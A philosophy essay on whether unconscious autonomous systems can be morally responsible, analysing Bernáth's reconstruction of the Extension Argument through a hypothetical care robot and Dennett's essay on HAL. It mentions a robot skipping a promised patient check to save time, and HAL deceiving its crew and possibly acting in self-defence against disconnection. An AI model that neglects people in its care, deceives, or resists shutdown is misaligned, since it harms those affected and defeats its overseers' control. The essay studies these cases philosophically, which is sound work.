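# Can agents without phenomenal consciousness be morally responsible? The extension argument for unconscious autonomous systems

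## What is being asked when we ask whether an unconscious system can be morally responsible?

Moral responsibility is the standing that makes someone a proper target of blame or praise for what they do. Philosophers generally attribute it to ordinary adults but not to very young children or non-human animals. Since the 1980s, a few have argued that machines could have it too, including machines that experience nothing. László Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, described this view as increasingly popular. He noticed that most of its defenders give roughly the same argument, which he reconstructed from their writings, named the Extension Argument, and judged too weak to support its conclusion.

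The machines in question are autonomous agents, meaning programs or robots that carry out fairly complex tasks without a human stepping in. Bernáth's examples are self-driving cars, caring robots, autonomous weapons and automated trading systems. "Autonomous" here means only that the machine needs little supervision, not that it can govern itself morally.

### The care robot

A hypothetical robot works nights on a hospital ward. It promises a patient to check on her at two o'clock, then skips the check to save time on the rest of its round. She gets up alone, falls and breaks her wrist. In the morning her daughter asks what happened. The robot replies that it had promised the check, that the patient was relying on it, and that saving a few minutes did not justify leaving her alone. It offers to make amends by sitting with her through the following nights. By stipulation, the robot has no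 experiences of any kind, including boredom on the round or regret in the morning.

Words like "promises" and "offers" here describe the robot's behaviour and leave open whether it understands what it is saying, which is a large part of the dispute. Bernáth's simpler example is an unconscious caring robot that follows or breaks the rules of good care without any idea why following them is good. The robot on the ward is a harder case because it can state those reasons when someone asks.

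It certainly helped to cause the fall. Bernáth grants this causal responsibility even to earthquakes and tornadoes. Moral responsibility requires more than causing an outcome, for people as well as machines. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused it, but it's doubtful that they are to blame for it.

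Legal liability is different again. The patient's lawyer will want to know who has to pay, and will probably look to the hospital or the manufacturer. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2021) says that a person with a claim over a digital product has to identify the responsible legal entity, prove the action, perhaps prove intent, find a court that will take the case and get it to enforce its decision. A claimant could do all of that without forming a view on whether a machine can deserve blame. A legislature could even make robots liable by statute and have an insurance fund pay their debts. That would settle who compensates the patient, but not whether it makes sense for her daughter to resent the robot.

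### Blame, in principle

Bernáth defines an agent as morally responsible if others could, in principle, appropriately blame it for violating a moral obligation or praise it for meeting one. He counts blame among what P. F. Strawson called the reactive attitudes. It involves some hostility, and the blamer would at least like the wrongdoer to feel remorse. A ward manager who records that a robot is unreliable and takes it off night shifts has not blamed it in this sense.

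The words "in principle" cover cases where nobody is in a position to blame the wrongdoer properly. Suppose nobody ever finds out that the robot skipped the check, or the only people who know are nurses who skip the same check themselves. A human wrongdoer doesn't escape responsibility by keeping her secret or having equally guilty colleagues. For Bernáth, it is enough that someone who had the right knowledge and wasn't guilty of the same wrong could appropriately blame her. He extends the point to the dead, whom nobody can punish now but whom somebody could have punished earlier. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, includes the same qualification in her account of responsibility for much the same reason.

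So the phrase lets us vary the circumstances around the act of blaming. It had better not let us vary the nature of the thing blamed, or a kettle would be responsible in principle, since we can always imagine a kettle with a mind. (Confusingly, the same phrase also does a second job in this debate. When philosophers ask whether an unconscious machine could "in principle" be responsible, they mean any such machine, however advanced, and not just the ones on sale.)

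Theories of moral responsibility differ over what "appropriately" means. Bernáth points out that his definition stays fairly neutral until someone says what makes blame appropriate. Some theorists say the agent must deserve the blame, or that blaming the agent must be fair. Consequentialists say it is enough that blaming the agent tends to have good results. The Extension Argument relies on this last reading, which matters for the care robot because blaming it might lead to fewer skipped checks even if the robot doesn't deserve blame.

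### Three things "responsible" can mean

Philosophers also disagree about whether there is one kind of moral responsibility or several. They commonly separate three senses, and the care robot looks different under each.

Attributability is about whether an act expresses the agent. Gary Watson, who contrasted it with accountability in the 1990s, held that attributable acts show where the agent stands on questions of value. If a corrupted timer made the robot miss its two o'clock check, the lapse does not reflect the robot's priorities. If the robot regularly ranks speed above patient safety, the skipped check does express something about it, though whether a machine's ranking amounts to a set of values is debatable.

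Answerability is about whether it makes sense to ask an agent for its reasons. Smith gives the example of her own height. You could ask her to explain why she is so short, but it would be absurd to demand that she justify it. "Why did you skip the check?" can be a request for either an explanation or a justification. An engineer who asks the robot this wants a fault report. The daughter wants a justification, and the robot seems to give her the right kind of answer when it admits that the time saved was not a good enough reason. Smith holds that people are answerable for whatever reflects their judgments about what counts as a reason for what, even if they did not consciously consider those reasons at the time.

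To hold someone accountable is to demand certain conduct of them and to respond with sanctions when they fall short. This raises questions of fairness that don't arise when we merely say what an act shows about someone. The robot's lack of feeling seems most damaging to the case for this kind of responsibility, because it is hard to see what would count as a sanction against something that doesn't mind anything that happens to it.

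David Shoemaker argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) that the three terms in the title name distinct conceptions of responsibility and that a complete theory needs all of them. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, ties them to character, judgment and regard for others, and allows that an agent may be responsible in one sense and not in another. Smith, replying to him in a paper with the same main title, thinks answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her view, what Shoemaker calls attributability is not a form of responsibility, and accountability is just answerability in cases where the agent has broken an obligation to somebody else.

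If Smith is right, the robot's responsibility depends almost entirely on whether the daughter's question makes sense when she asks it of the robot. If it does, the robot is also open to moral criticism, because it broke a promise. If Shoemaker is right, the robot could be answerable for skipping the check without being an appropriate target for anger. Bernáth defines responsibility in terms of hostility and a wish for remorse, which is closer to accountability than to answerability. A defender of unconscious responsibility who shows only that a machine can explain itself has therefore not obviously shown that it meets Bernáth's definition.

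### What the robot lacks

In everyday English, "unconscious" mostly means asleep or knocked out. *Consciousness and Morality* (Shepherd and Levy 2020) lists being awake as one of four things philosophers mean by "consciousness". The robot is unconscious in a different sense, because it lacks phenomenal consciousness. A being is phenomenally conscious if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that being. The experiences needn't be pleasant or painful, and the experience of seeing a square is enough.

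Access consciousness, a term Ned Block introduced in 1995, is the availability of information for thinking, reasoning, planning and the control of action. The care robot has this, or at least something that functions the same way, because its record of the promise is available when it plans its round and when it answers the daughter. Those who think an unconscious system can be morally responsible don't need to defend a machine without access consciousness. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Jen Semler (2025) thinks a being with no experience could be a moral agent, but takes access consciousness to be straightforwardly necessary.

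Sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, is narrower than phenomenal consciousness. In SciTechDaily's *We May Never Know if AI Is Conscious, Says Cambridge Philosopher*, the philosopher Tom McClelland gives the example of a self-driving car that experiences the road in front of it. He says this would be a huge deal scientifically but wouldn't matter ethically, though an emotional response to the destination would be different. The care robot has no experiences, so it lacks both phenomenal consciousness and sentience, but each lack can support a different objection. The objection that blame must be able to hurt concerns the lack of sentience, while the objection that nothing could matter to a being with no inner life at all may concern more than that.

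Writers do not always keep to these meanings. Bernáth notes that Daniel Dennett, one of the philosophers he credits with the Extension Argument, says consciousness is necessary for responsibility. But Dennett uses the word to mean a complex structure of beliefs about beliefs and desires about desires. A machine could have that structure and still lack phenomenal consciousness.

The philosophical zombie is the cleanest way to isolate phenomenal consciousness. It is an imagined duplicate of a human being that functions and behaves exactly as the human does but has no experience. Elamrani (2025), in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, traces the thought experiment to Robert Kirk in 1974 and David Chalmers in 1996. Semler describes a zombie that touches a hot stove, screams and pulls its hand back, but feels no pain. If you are morally responsible for something and your zombie twin is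 not, then experience must make the difference, because nothing else differs between you. Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies" to argue that they are not moral agents.

Unlike a zombie, the care robot need not work anything like a human being. If the lack of experience disqualifies the zombie from moral responsibility, it disqualifies the robot too. But even if the zombie can be responsible, the robot might not be, for some other reason such as not really understanding promises.

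The stipulation also may not be coherent. Functionalists hold that mental states are defined by what they do. On a thoroughgoing version of this view, anything that did everything a human mind does would be conscious, so zombies would be impossible. The care robot example is easier to accept because it doesn't require a full duplicate of a human mind, though opinions differ on how much a machine could do without experience. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge. There was no listed task for which most of the researchers thought so.

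### Having the capacity and using it

Semler defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, roughly a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. She distinguishes two easily confused claims. The first is that a being must be conscious to have the capacity for moral agency. The second is that consciousness must play a part each time a moral agent exercises that capacity.

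The second claim already has many critics, who use human examples. Semler mentions drivers who aren't aware of every press of the brake. Shepherd and Levy discuss philosophers who deny that we must be aware of what makes an act morally significant to be responsible for it. A familiar case is Huckleberry Finn, who helps the runaway slave Jim escape although he believes he ought to turn him in. Many readers think Huck deserves credit for responding to Jim's humanity, even though he wouldn't describe his actions that way.

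Even if all that is right, it does little to show that the care robot could be responsible, because Huck and the driver are conscious beings throughout. A lifetime of conscious experience may have made them moral agents, who can then act well without attending to what they are doing. The robot has never had any such experience. The inference does work in the other direction, since if every responsible act required consciousness, a being that is never conscious could never perform one. But showing that people can act responsibly on autopilot does not settle the capacity question, which is the one Semler takes up and the one at issue here.

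Even a robot capable of moral responsibility might not be to blame for this particular fall. Perhaps another patient down the corridor had stopped breathing, or the robot could not have known that the patient who fell would try to get up. We accept such excuses from nurses, and they apply only to a being that could have been responsible.

### Owing and being owed

A moral agent can owe things to others. A moral patient is a being to whom others owe something, such as not hurting it. Babies are patients but not agents, and most people think the same of many animals. If the defenders of unconscious responsibility are right, the care robot would be an unusual case, an agent that is not a patient. It could wrong the person it cares for by breaking its promise, but nobody could wrong the robot.

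Shepherd and Levy treat the two questions separately, and different considerations bear on each. A popular view bases moral patiency on sentience. On this view, a being that can suffer has interests that others have a duty not to frustrate, whether or not it can act for moral reasons. Other views start elsewhere. Levy has argued that adult humans' serious interest in staying alive depends on access consciousness, because that interest requires plans and desires about the future. Bernáth also separates the two questions, saying that the case against holding unconscious machines responsible does not show that they lack moral rights.

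People who have never read this literature also distinguish the two. When Dreksler and colleagues asked about AI systems that respondents felt confident had subjective experience, strong majorities of the researchers and the public agreed that such systems should have responsibilities, such as being accountable for their actions. Support for protecting them was much weaker than support for protecting animals. The question covered only systems with experience, so the results don't show what the same people would say about the care robot.

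Whether a robot is a moral patient may still bear on whether it is a moral agent. Perhaps only a being that can suffer harm can be held to account, in which case not being a patient would count against the robot's being an agent. But that claim needs an argument, and it seems obvious only if we have already merged the two questions.

### Why the question does not wait for the science

Bernáth could write in 2021 that virtually everyone thought it a mistake to attribute experience to existing machines. The 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), supports him. About 82 per cent rejected or leaned against the idea that current AI systems were conscious, and about 3 per cent accepted or leaned towards it. The 67 experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gave a median probability of 90 per cent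 that conscious computers are possible in principle and 20 per cent that they will exist by 2030, though the sample may lean towards people who find them likely. Nautilus' *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn’t Human-Like?* (2026) reports that leading consciousness researchers "disagree sharply" about whether machines can be conscious at all. In *Unconscious by default?* (2026), the neuroscientist Steve Fleming doubts both "of course AI is not conscious" and "your AI is probably already conscious".

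None of this affects the case of the care robot, which is stipulated to lack experience. If a real machine turns out to be conscious, the case doesn't describe it. But the uncertainty arguably makes the question more pressing. McClelland thinks we may never have a reliable test for machine consciousness. If responsibility requires experience, we can't tell whether a machine is responsible without knowing whether it has experience. If it doesn't, the daughter could in theory find out whether the robot is to blame before anyone solves the problem of consciousness.

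## How does the extension argument run?

The Extension Argument is a critic's reconstruction, so a flaw in how its parts fit may be Bernáth's and not its defenders'. In slightly plainer words than he uses, it goes like this:

1. No Difference Premise: highly developed unconscious agents and fully developed humans do not differ metaphysically in any way that bears on moral responsibility.
2. Consequentialist Responsibility Premise: if there is no such difference, then whether we should hold either of them responsible depends on the overall value of the results.
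3. Possibility Premise: it may, in principle, turn out that holding unconscious agents responsible has good results overall.
4. Revised Responsibility Premise: if holding a type of being responsible has good results overall, then beings of that type are morally responsible.

Therefore it may, in principle, turn out that unconscious agents are morally responsible.

This conclusion is modest in that it doesn't imply that any machine is responsible now or ever will be. Bernáth notes that nobody who argues along these lines wants people to start blaming machines without evidence that it helps. But the conclusion concerns full moral responsibility. Other writers have claimed only some weaker kind for machines, and Bernáth treats their arguments separately.

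### What each premise is for

"Metaphysically" in the No Difference Premise means in respect of what a thing is, as opposed to how people treat it. The premise allows that humans have experiences and the care robot has none, but denies that this matters for responsibility. It is there to answer the obvious objection that something with no inner life is the wrong kind of thing to blame. Imagine a nurse who skips the same two o'clock check to save time. She might feel impatient beforehand and guilty afterwards. According to the No Difference Premise, those feelings don't make her a candidate for blame in a way that the robot is not. (Defenders usually appeal to science here, claiming that experience as such has no effect on what anyone does.)

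The premise includes much more than consciousness. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä sort the capacities that people have thought necessary for moral agency into six groups: intentionality, rationality and action, sentience, autonomy, normative understanding, and sociality and personhood. Consciousness is one item in the sentience group. The words "highly developed" cover many of the other capacities, because a robot that can't yet reflect on its values isn't developed enough to count. Hakli and Mäkelä observe that when a philosopher names a capacity that robots lack, roboticists tend to reply that they can build it into the next generation.

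Engineers can't change the fact that they made the robot, though, and Hakli and Mäkelä think this could be enough to disqualify it. Even if a robot had every capacity on the list, including consciousness and emotions, they argue that it might still not be responsible, because it matters how an agent came by its values. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who describes pairs of people with identical mental capacities, where one person acquired her values authentically and the other was manipulated into hers. Mele counts only the first as autonomous. If the robot's preference for speed over safety is like an implanted value, the No Difference Premise is false for a reason unrelated to experience.

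Even if the premise is true, someone could still ask why we should hold anyone responsible, nurse or robot. Under the Consequentialist Responsibility Premise, the answer depends on the results of doing so, which may differ between nurses and robots. If blaming nurses makes wards safer, while blaming robots only helps hospital managers avoid blame, we should keep blaming nurses but not robots, even though the two don't differ metaphysically in any relevant way. So the argument is not that robots are responsible because humans are.

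According to the Possibility Premise, machines might pass this test. Suppose the hospital starts holding its robots to account. Robots of this model register the complaints and stop skipping checks, and patients' families feel that somebody has answered them. There may be drawbacks too, such as managers taking less care over which robots they buy. If the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, holding the robots responsible has good results overall, even if the robots don't mind being blamed. Bernáth thinks it rather trivial that this could happen, but he takes the words "turn out" to add the more debatable claim that people could find out that it had happened.

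Even if all of this is true, the robot might not be responsible. Bernáth points out that holding an agent responsible could conceivably benefit everyone although the agent wasn't responsible. The Revised Responsibility Premise rules that out by making good results sufficient for responsibility. Because the premise applies to types of being, one occasion on which blame backfires would not matter. It also uses "if", not "only if", so it leaves open whether beings whom it does no good to blame are responsible.

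### Which premises carry the conclusion

Call the claim that holding unconscious agents responsible has good results overall *G*, and the claim that they are morally responsible *R*. With ◇ for "possibly" and □ for "necessarily", the last two premises and the conclusion look like this:

◇*G*

□(*G* → *R*)

∴ ◇*R*

This argument is valid. If it is possible for blaming robots to do good, and robots are necessarily responsible whenever blaming them does good, then it is possible for robots to be responsible.

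The box in the second line is an addition, since Bernáth's wording has only a plain "if". The argument doesn't work without it. Suppose that blaming robots in fact does no good. Standard logic counts a conditional as true when its "if" part is false, so *G* → *R* would be true as things stand, whatever responsibility is. But robots could still lack responsibility in the circumstances where blaming them would do good. The conclusion follows only if the Revised Responsibility Premise holds in every possible situation that the Possibility Premise might refer to. That seems a fair reading, because the Revised Responsibility Premise is meant to state what is enough for responsibility, not a coincidence.

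The words "turn out" make the conclusion ambiguous. It may mean that people could discover that robots are responsible. To discover this, they would have to know both that blaming robots does good and that good results are enough for responsibility. Or it may mean only that robots could be responsible, whether or not anyone discovers it. Doubt about whether anyone could measure the effects of blaming machines is a problem only for the first reading.

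Either way, the deduction doesn't need the No Difference Premise or the Consequentialist Responsibility Premise, though Bernáth lists them with the others and doesn't remark on this. They seem to be there to make the Revised Responsibility Premise more believable, since most people who wonder whether a nurse was responsible for a fall don't ask what good it would do to blame her. They think she either was or wasn't, because of something about her and what she did. According to the No Difference Premise, no such feature separates her from the robot. According to the Consequentialist Responsibility Premise, results should guide us instead. Someone who accepts both may find it natural to say that responsibility itself depends on results, but they don't have to.

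A critic might refute the No Difference Premise by showing that experience does bear on responsibility, perhaps because it affects how people deliberate. The Consequentialist Responsibility Premise would then no longer help the defender, because it applies only if there is no relevant difference. But the two premises in the deduction would still yield the conclusion. The critic would have removed a reason for believing one of them, maybe the best reason, and the defender would have to find another.

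If the critic showed that responsibility *requires* experience, that would contradict the conclusion. It would also make the Revised Responsibility Premise false if blaming unconscious machines could ever do good. But showing that experience is required takes more than showing that it makes some difference. For example, a deaf nurse can still be responsible for her rounds, even though hearing affects how well a nurse does them.

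Søvik (2022), in *How a non-conscious robot could be an agent*, concludes without much of the usual support that an advanced robot could have much the same responsibility as a human, with some important differences. Those who think robots could be responsible typically argue, he says, either that human minds are not very different from machines or that consciousness is irrelevant. He instead holds that humans have a non-physical consciousness that robots lack, and he agrees that an agent's internal states are what matter.

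He reaches this conclusion with a results-based theory that he adapts from Manuel Vargas, on which we hold people responsible as a general strategy for cultivating good behaviour. The theory is narrower than the Revised Responsibility Premise because it requires blame to work by influencing how an agent deliberates, so that the agent wants to act differently. The premise as Bernáth words it has no such restriction, so it could be enough if blaming the care robot did good only by comforting patients' families.

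Others reach the conclusion without mentioning results. Semler, for example, argues that a being with no experience could act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding, all of which moral agency requires. Her argument does not depend on any premise of the Extension Argument.

The argument could also be rewritten so that all four premises do some work. Replace the Revised Responsibility Premise with the claim that if we *should* hold a type of being responsible, then beings of that type are responsible. Now the No Difference Premise and the Consequentialist Responsibility Premise together say that results decide whether we should hold robots responsible. The Possibility Premise says that the results might be good, so it may turn out that we should. The replacement then takes us from there to the robots' being responsible. (As before, the premises have to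 hold in the circumstances where the results are good.)

This version arguably fits Bernáth's discussion better, because he introduces his fourth premise by asking whether a being could be an appropriate target of blame and yet not be responsible. But it is easier to attack, since refuting the No Difference Premise is now enough to make the argument fail. His own version avoids that problem but needs a much stronger fourth premise, which applies to any type of being, however little it resembles us.

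### Likeness, usefulness and really being responsible

The extension argument combines three claims: we hold people responsible because doing so works, a clever enough robot is no different, and so the robot could be responsible too. A person can accept any one of these claims without accepting the others.

One principle is parity, which holds that whatever is true of humans is also true of machines that are like them in the relevant respects. Sullins, in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, uses it against Selmer Bringsjord, who argues that robots can't be moral agents because they do only what their programming makes them do. Bringsjord's example is a robot called PERI, whose program determines whether it holds on to a globe, which represents a good act, or drops it, which represents a bad one. The programmers could add a random factor so that PERI surprised them, but then chance would determine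 the act and PERI still wouldn't be choosing freely. Sullins replies that upbringing, culture and brain chemistry program us as well. If Bringsjord is right about PERI, he says, "then we are not moral agents either". Neither argument depends on whether it would be useful to blame PERI.

Ascription by results is the separate idea that we should decide whom to hold responsible by asking what good it would do. You could apply that test to people without having any view about machines. Treating the matter as ours to decide also doesn't tell us how to decide it. Bryson thinks we can't discover whether AI should have the standing of a moral agent or patient, because societies are constantly constructing their ethical systems along with their machines. She thinks we have to decide what we ought to do, and she argues against giving AI that standing. On the ward, that would mean not treating the robot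 as the culprit.

The remaining step is from "it is right to hold the robot responsible" to "the robot is responsible". Many people who accept that blame is useful would not take this step. Bernáth mentions Saul Smilansky, who recommends keeping the concept of moral responsibility even if nobody is really responsible, because giving it up would have unwelcome effects. A hospital could similarly defend blaming its robots by showing the patient's daughter figures proving that wards are safer when families blame the machines, but she could reasonably ask whether the robot was actually to blame. Dennett's reply, roughly, is that nobody has any reason to care about a kind of responsibility that has no social use. Without something like that reply, the argument could show at most that blaming robots might be a good policy.

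### Parity in reverse

Sullins assumes that humans are moral agents and concludes that Bringsjord's demand for a robust free will must be irrelevant. But parity implies only that humans and relevantly similar machines are either all moral agents or all not, so someone who finds Bringsjord's demand convincing could conclude that none of them are. Bernáth makes the same point about the Extension Argument. If no relevant difference separates humans from machines, we could classify ourselves as "non-responsible bio-robots" instead of counting some machines as responsible.

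Some philosophers accept the part of this view that concerns humans. According to *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility*, most sceptics think that what we do and the way we are ultimately result from factors beyond our control, whether determinism, chance or luck. They conclude that nobody is ever responsible in the sense needed to deserve resentment or moral anger. On this view, the daughter in the ward example has no more reason to resent a negligent nurse than to resent the robot. The sceptics can still allow sanctions against the nurse for other purposes, such as deterrence or rehabilitation.

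The risk is greatest for those who argue for parity by stressing how mechanical people are. In *Should Autonomous Agents Be Liable for What They Do?*, Hage (2016) says his point is that human beings are like autonomous agents, not the reverse. He acknowledges that the analogy supports holding machines responsible only if we assume that humans can be held responsible despite this likeness. A sceptic could accept the likeness and reject that assumption.

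Parity excludes the view that one group is responsible and the other isn't. Most people hold a version of this view in which only humans are responsible. Sullins reports that Joseph Emile Nadeau held the opposite version. Nadeau thought an act is free only if the agent has fully thought out the reasons for it, which requires something like a strict logical theorem prover. He held that human brains contain nothing of the kind, but that engineers could put one in a robot, which might then be the first truly moral agent on earth. Hakli and Mäkelä also leave open, at the start of their inquiry, the possibility that robots are responsible and humans are not.

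In the Extension Argument, only the consequentialist premises block the sceptical conclusion. The Consequentialist Responsibility Premise blocks the inference that we should stop holding people responsible, because it makes that depend on the results. The Revised Responsibility Premise blocks the inference that nobody is responsible, because it makes good results sufficient for responsibility. Both premises block these inferences only if holding people responsible does good. The argument doesn't include that claim, since its Possibility Premise is about machines, so a defender who wants to maintain that humans are responsible has to add it. Bernáth notes that philosophers disagree about whether it is true.

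Even with that addition, the sceptic may not be convinced. Bernáth describes an ethical concern that supports the sceptic: if neither humans nor machines can deserve blame, it would be unfair to hold either responsible, however useful that was. The consequentialist premises make a being responsible only in a sense that doesn't require desert. The sceptic can therefore agree that the nurse and the robot are both responsible in that sense, and still tell the daughter that neither deserves her anger.

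## Who has made the argument, and how much of it does each accept?

Bernáth credits the full Extension Argument to Jaap Hage and Daniel Dennett, and incomplete versions of it to William Bechtel and John Sullins. But the passages he quotes from Hage and Dennett support all four premises only when taken together. He quotes Hage for the No Difference Premise, the Possibility Premise, and the idea that good consequences can justify holding an agent responsible. He quotes only Dennett for the Revised Responsibility Premise, the step from good results to actually being responsible. None of the Dennett passages is about whether blaming machines could do any good.

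They may accept the missing premises elsewhere, so their own writings are worth checking. Dennett's main text is an essay about HAL, the computer that kills four astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It first appeared in 1997, and a reprint, *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, followed in 2020. The table lists the essay separately from his books because it is the only work Bernáth combines that deals directly with the responsibility of machines.

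| | No Difference | Consequentialist Responsibility | Possibility | Revised Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hage | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Dennett on HAL | In part | Absent | Absent | Conflicts with it |
| Dennett's other books, as Bernáth quotes them | In part | Yes, for people | Absent | Yes, for people |
| Bechtel | In part | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Sullins | Yes | Absent | Absent | Absent |

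### Hage on ascribing responsibility

Hage's analogy between people and machines depends on his view of what responsibility is. He holds that intentions are something we ascribe. We ascribe them to ourselves because of how it feels to act, and to other people because they seem to be like us. He contrasts this with the realist view of agency, in which the intention behind an act exists whether or not anyone notices it. He thinks we also decide what counts as an act. If a father deliberately leaves his baby unfed, we say he has done something, even if he was sitting still.

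Hage says the same about causes, at least when a court names one event as the cause of some damage, and then about responsibility for causing things. In a passage that Bernáth quotes, he says that we can find facts in the world that give us grounds for ascribing responsibility, but we can't find responsibility itself the way we might find a pond in a forest.

If that is right, nobody can discover that the care robot isn't responsible. In theory people could ascribe responsibility to anything, and they have ascribed it to gods, animals and organisations. So Hage asks whether it would be desirable to ascribe it to machines. Hage rejects the objection that it would be undesirable because a robot, unlike a nurse, can't deserve to bear the consequences of a skipped check, arguing that the nurse doesn't deserve to bear them either.

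Hage's argument depends on what it means to say that someone could have acted differently. Suppose Claude has a car accident because his children are quarrelling in the back seat. If we hold every fact fixed, including the quarrel, then either Claude was bound to have the accident or it was a matter of chance that he did. Hage thinks neither leaves anything up to Claude. If we ignore the quarrel and consider only Claude's general ability to drive, we can say that he could have avoided the accident. But Hage thinks that deciding which facts to ignore is already part of judging Claude responsible, so it can't also justify the judgment. A defender of desert could reply that Claude's general ability to drive is a real fact about him, and that there are good reasons to care about it that don't assume he is to blame. To answer this objection, Hage needs more than the observation that we choose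 which facts to consider.

Hage rejects desert and then considers what purposes holding agents responsible might serve. Doing so might change the agent's own behaviour, change the behaviour of others, or satisfy people who want wrongdoers to bear the consequences. Hage admits that this last purpose may not apply to machines, since most people don't regard them as real agents. He also expects people to learn less from what happens to a machine than from what happens to a person. The case for holding a machine responsible therefore depends largely on whether doing so changes the machine's own behaviour.

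That could happen through the programmer, who makes the program more careful because she knows that people will hold it responsible. Hage is more interested in a program that knows this itself and takes it into account in deciding what to do. Such a program would need an aim wider than one narrow task, such as the well-being of society or maximising its profits, to give it a reason to care about the consequences. Hage knew of no working system like this but thought it quite likely that people could already build one. The care robot, for example, would weigh the risk of a complaint against the minutes saved by skipping a check. It wouldn't have to feel bad about the complaint to meet the condition.

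Hage cautiously concludes that it is sometimes desirable to hold both humans and autonomous agents responsible. This is stronger than the Possibility Premise, which is only the claim that it may turn out to be desirable. But his conclusion is weaker than Bernáth's in another respect. Bernáth's definition of moral responsibility involves the kind of blame in which people resent an agent or want it to feel remorse. One of Hage's stated aims is to show that machines could be legally liable, by which he means that they would have to bear the consequences. He allows that liability can also be moral, but a trading program that pays its fines and then trades more cautiously could still meet his requirements, and it's far from clear that anyone could appropriately blame it in Bernáth's sense.

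It's also doubtful that Hage accepts the Revised Responsibility Premise as Bernáth words it. If responsibility results from ascription, the robot becomes responsible when people ascribe responsibility to it. According to the premise, it is responsible as long as ascribing responsibility to robots would do good, even if nobody ever does. Hage's view supports a different claim, that people should start ascribing responsibility to robots.

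### Dennett on HAL

Dennett starts from the legal concept of *mens rea*, the guilty mind that turns a killing into a murder. He quotes a philosophy dictionary's definition, by which it can be a purpose, a belief or negligence. It doesn't require guilt, remorse or any other emotion, and the law doesn't excuse murderers for being cold-blooded. His example is Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, who would fully satisfy the requirement.

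The example is weaker than a defender of the Extension Argument needs. Spock lacks emotions, but he presumably sees the bridge of his ship and hears the alarms, so he isn't a zombie. At most, the example shows that a being without emotions can meet a legal condition for guilt. It doesn't show that a being with no experience at all can meet that condition, or that either being can be morally blameworthy.

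Dennett then turns to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. He calls it an intentional system, meaning we can explain and predict what it does by attributing beliefs and desires to it. He thinks Deep Blue deserves the credit for the win, because none of its designers found the winning moves. In the same way, we might congratulate Kasparov's teachers when he wins, but they didn't beat his opponent. Still, Dennett doesn't think this is enough for full moral responsibility, because a machine that can only play chess has no opportunity to do wrong, not even by cheating.

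Dennett explicitly says that a machine would also need higher-order intentionality to be morally responsible. It would have to form beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. Deep Blue monitors itself in a small way, since it doesn't search the same branch of possible moves twice, but that is a fixed policy built into it. It can't notice a bad habit in its own play, criticise it and try to change. For the higher-order condition, a draft of the essay, Dennett (1996), *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, cites a 1976 work of his that isn't among the works Bernáth combines.

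HAL seems to meet this condition. It says that it can't rid itself of a suspicion about the mission, which is a thought about its own thinking. It also assures the crew of an enthusiasm it may not have. Dennett thinks a being that can mean what it says must also be able to say what it doesn't mean, and so to deceive.

He adds that a moral agent needs a modicum of "understanding or empathy about the human condition". Dennett introduces this as a kind of knowledge of the world, though it might look like a demand for feeling. He doesn't require much of it, saying that we hold plenty of people responsible who can't imagine themselves in someone else's position. The care robot could arguably meet this condition by knowing that elderly patients get up alone when nobody comes, and that falls frighten them as well as hurt them. Dennett doesn't discuss in the essay whether anyone could really understand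 fright without ever having felt it.

Dennett thinks the only practical way for HAL to get this knowledge would be to live for a time in a humanoid body, but that in principle it doesn't matter how HAL gets it. Someone could write the same information into a machine by hand, including memories of a childhood it never had. The machine would then have the same abilities and dispositions as one that had really lived that life, and Dennett says it would deserve the same moral standing. Hakli and Mäkelä disagree, because they think a robot's origins could disqualify it however capable it is. If Dennett is right, their objection to the No Difference Premise fails.

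Later in the essay, Dennett returns to emotion and considers why HAL says it is afraid when its crewmate Dave disconnects it. Programmers might have given it stock phrases to use at suitable moments, or it might have internal states that shift its attention and set its priorities much as fear does in us. Dennett leaves open whether these states would be real emotions, but he thinks HAL would have good reason to have them. He cites Antonio Damasio's work with brain-damaged people whose imperturbability severely impairs their decision-making. So although Spock's lack of emotion doesn't rule out legal guilt, Dennett suspects that a machine making quick practical decisions would need something that functions like emotion.

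The rest of the essay is about whether HAL has an excuse, such as insanity, training that amounted to brainwashing, or self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* treats this as an implicit argument that if such excuses can seriously apply to HAL, then HAL is the sort of thing that could have been responsible. That inference is reasonable, but the self-defence excuse makes HAL an awkward example for the Extension Argument. In defending HAL, Dennett quotes Arthur C. Clarke's novel, in which disconnection would throw HAL into "an unimaginable state of unconsciousness". A machine that has never been conscious has no such loss to fear. Dennett also says that HAL may have these excuses "even though he is a conscious agent".

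### Is the combination fair to Dennett?

The essay contains no argument that blaming HAL would have good results, or that good results would make HAL responsible. Bernáth gets those claims from *Elbow Room* (1984), in which Dennett defends holding people responsible because it makes them behave better. He takes Dennett's views on belief and consciousness from a 1971 paper on intentional systems and from *Consciousness Explained* (1991). Bernáth says that readers need these other works to get the full argument.

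The Revised Responsibility Premise and the HAL essay don't quite fit together as parts of one philosopher's view. The premise makes good results sufficient for responsibility. If blaming Deep Blue did more good than harm, perhaps by consoling Kasparov's fans, then machines like it would be morally responsible. According to the HAL essay, they can't be, however good the results, because they lack higher-order intentionality.

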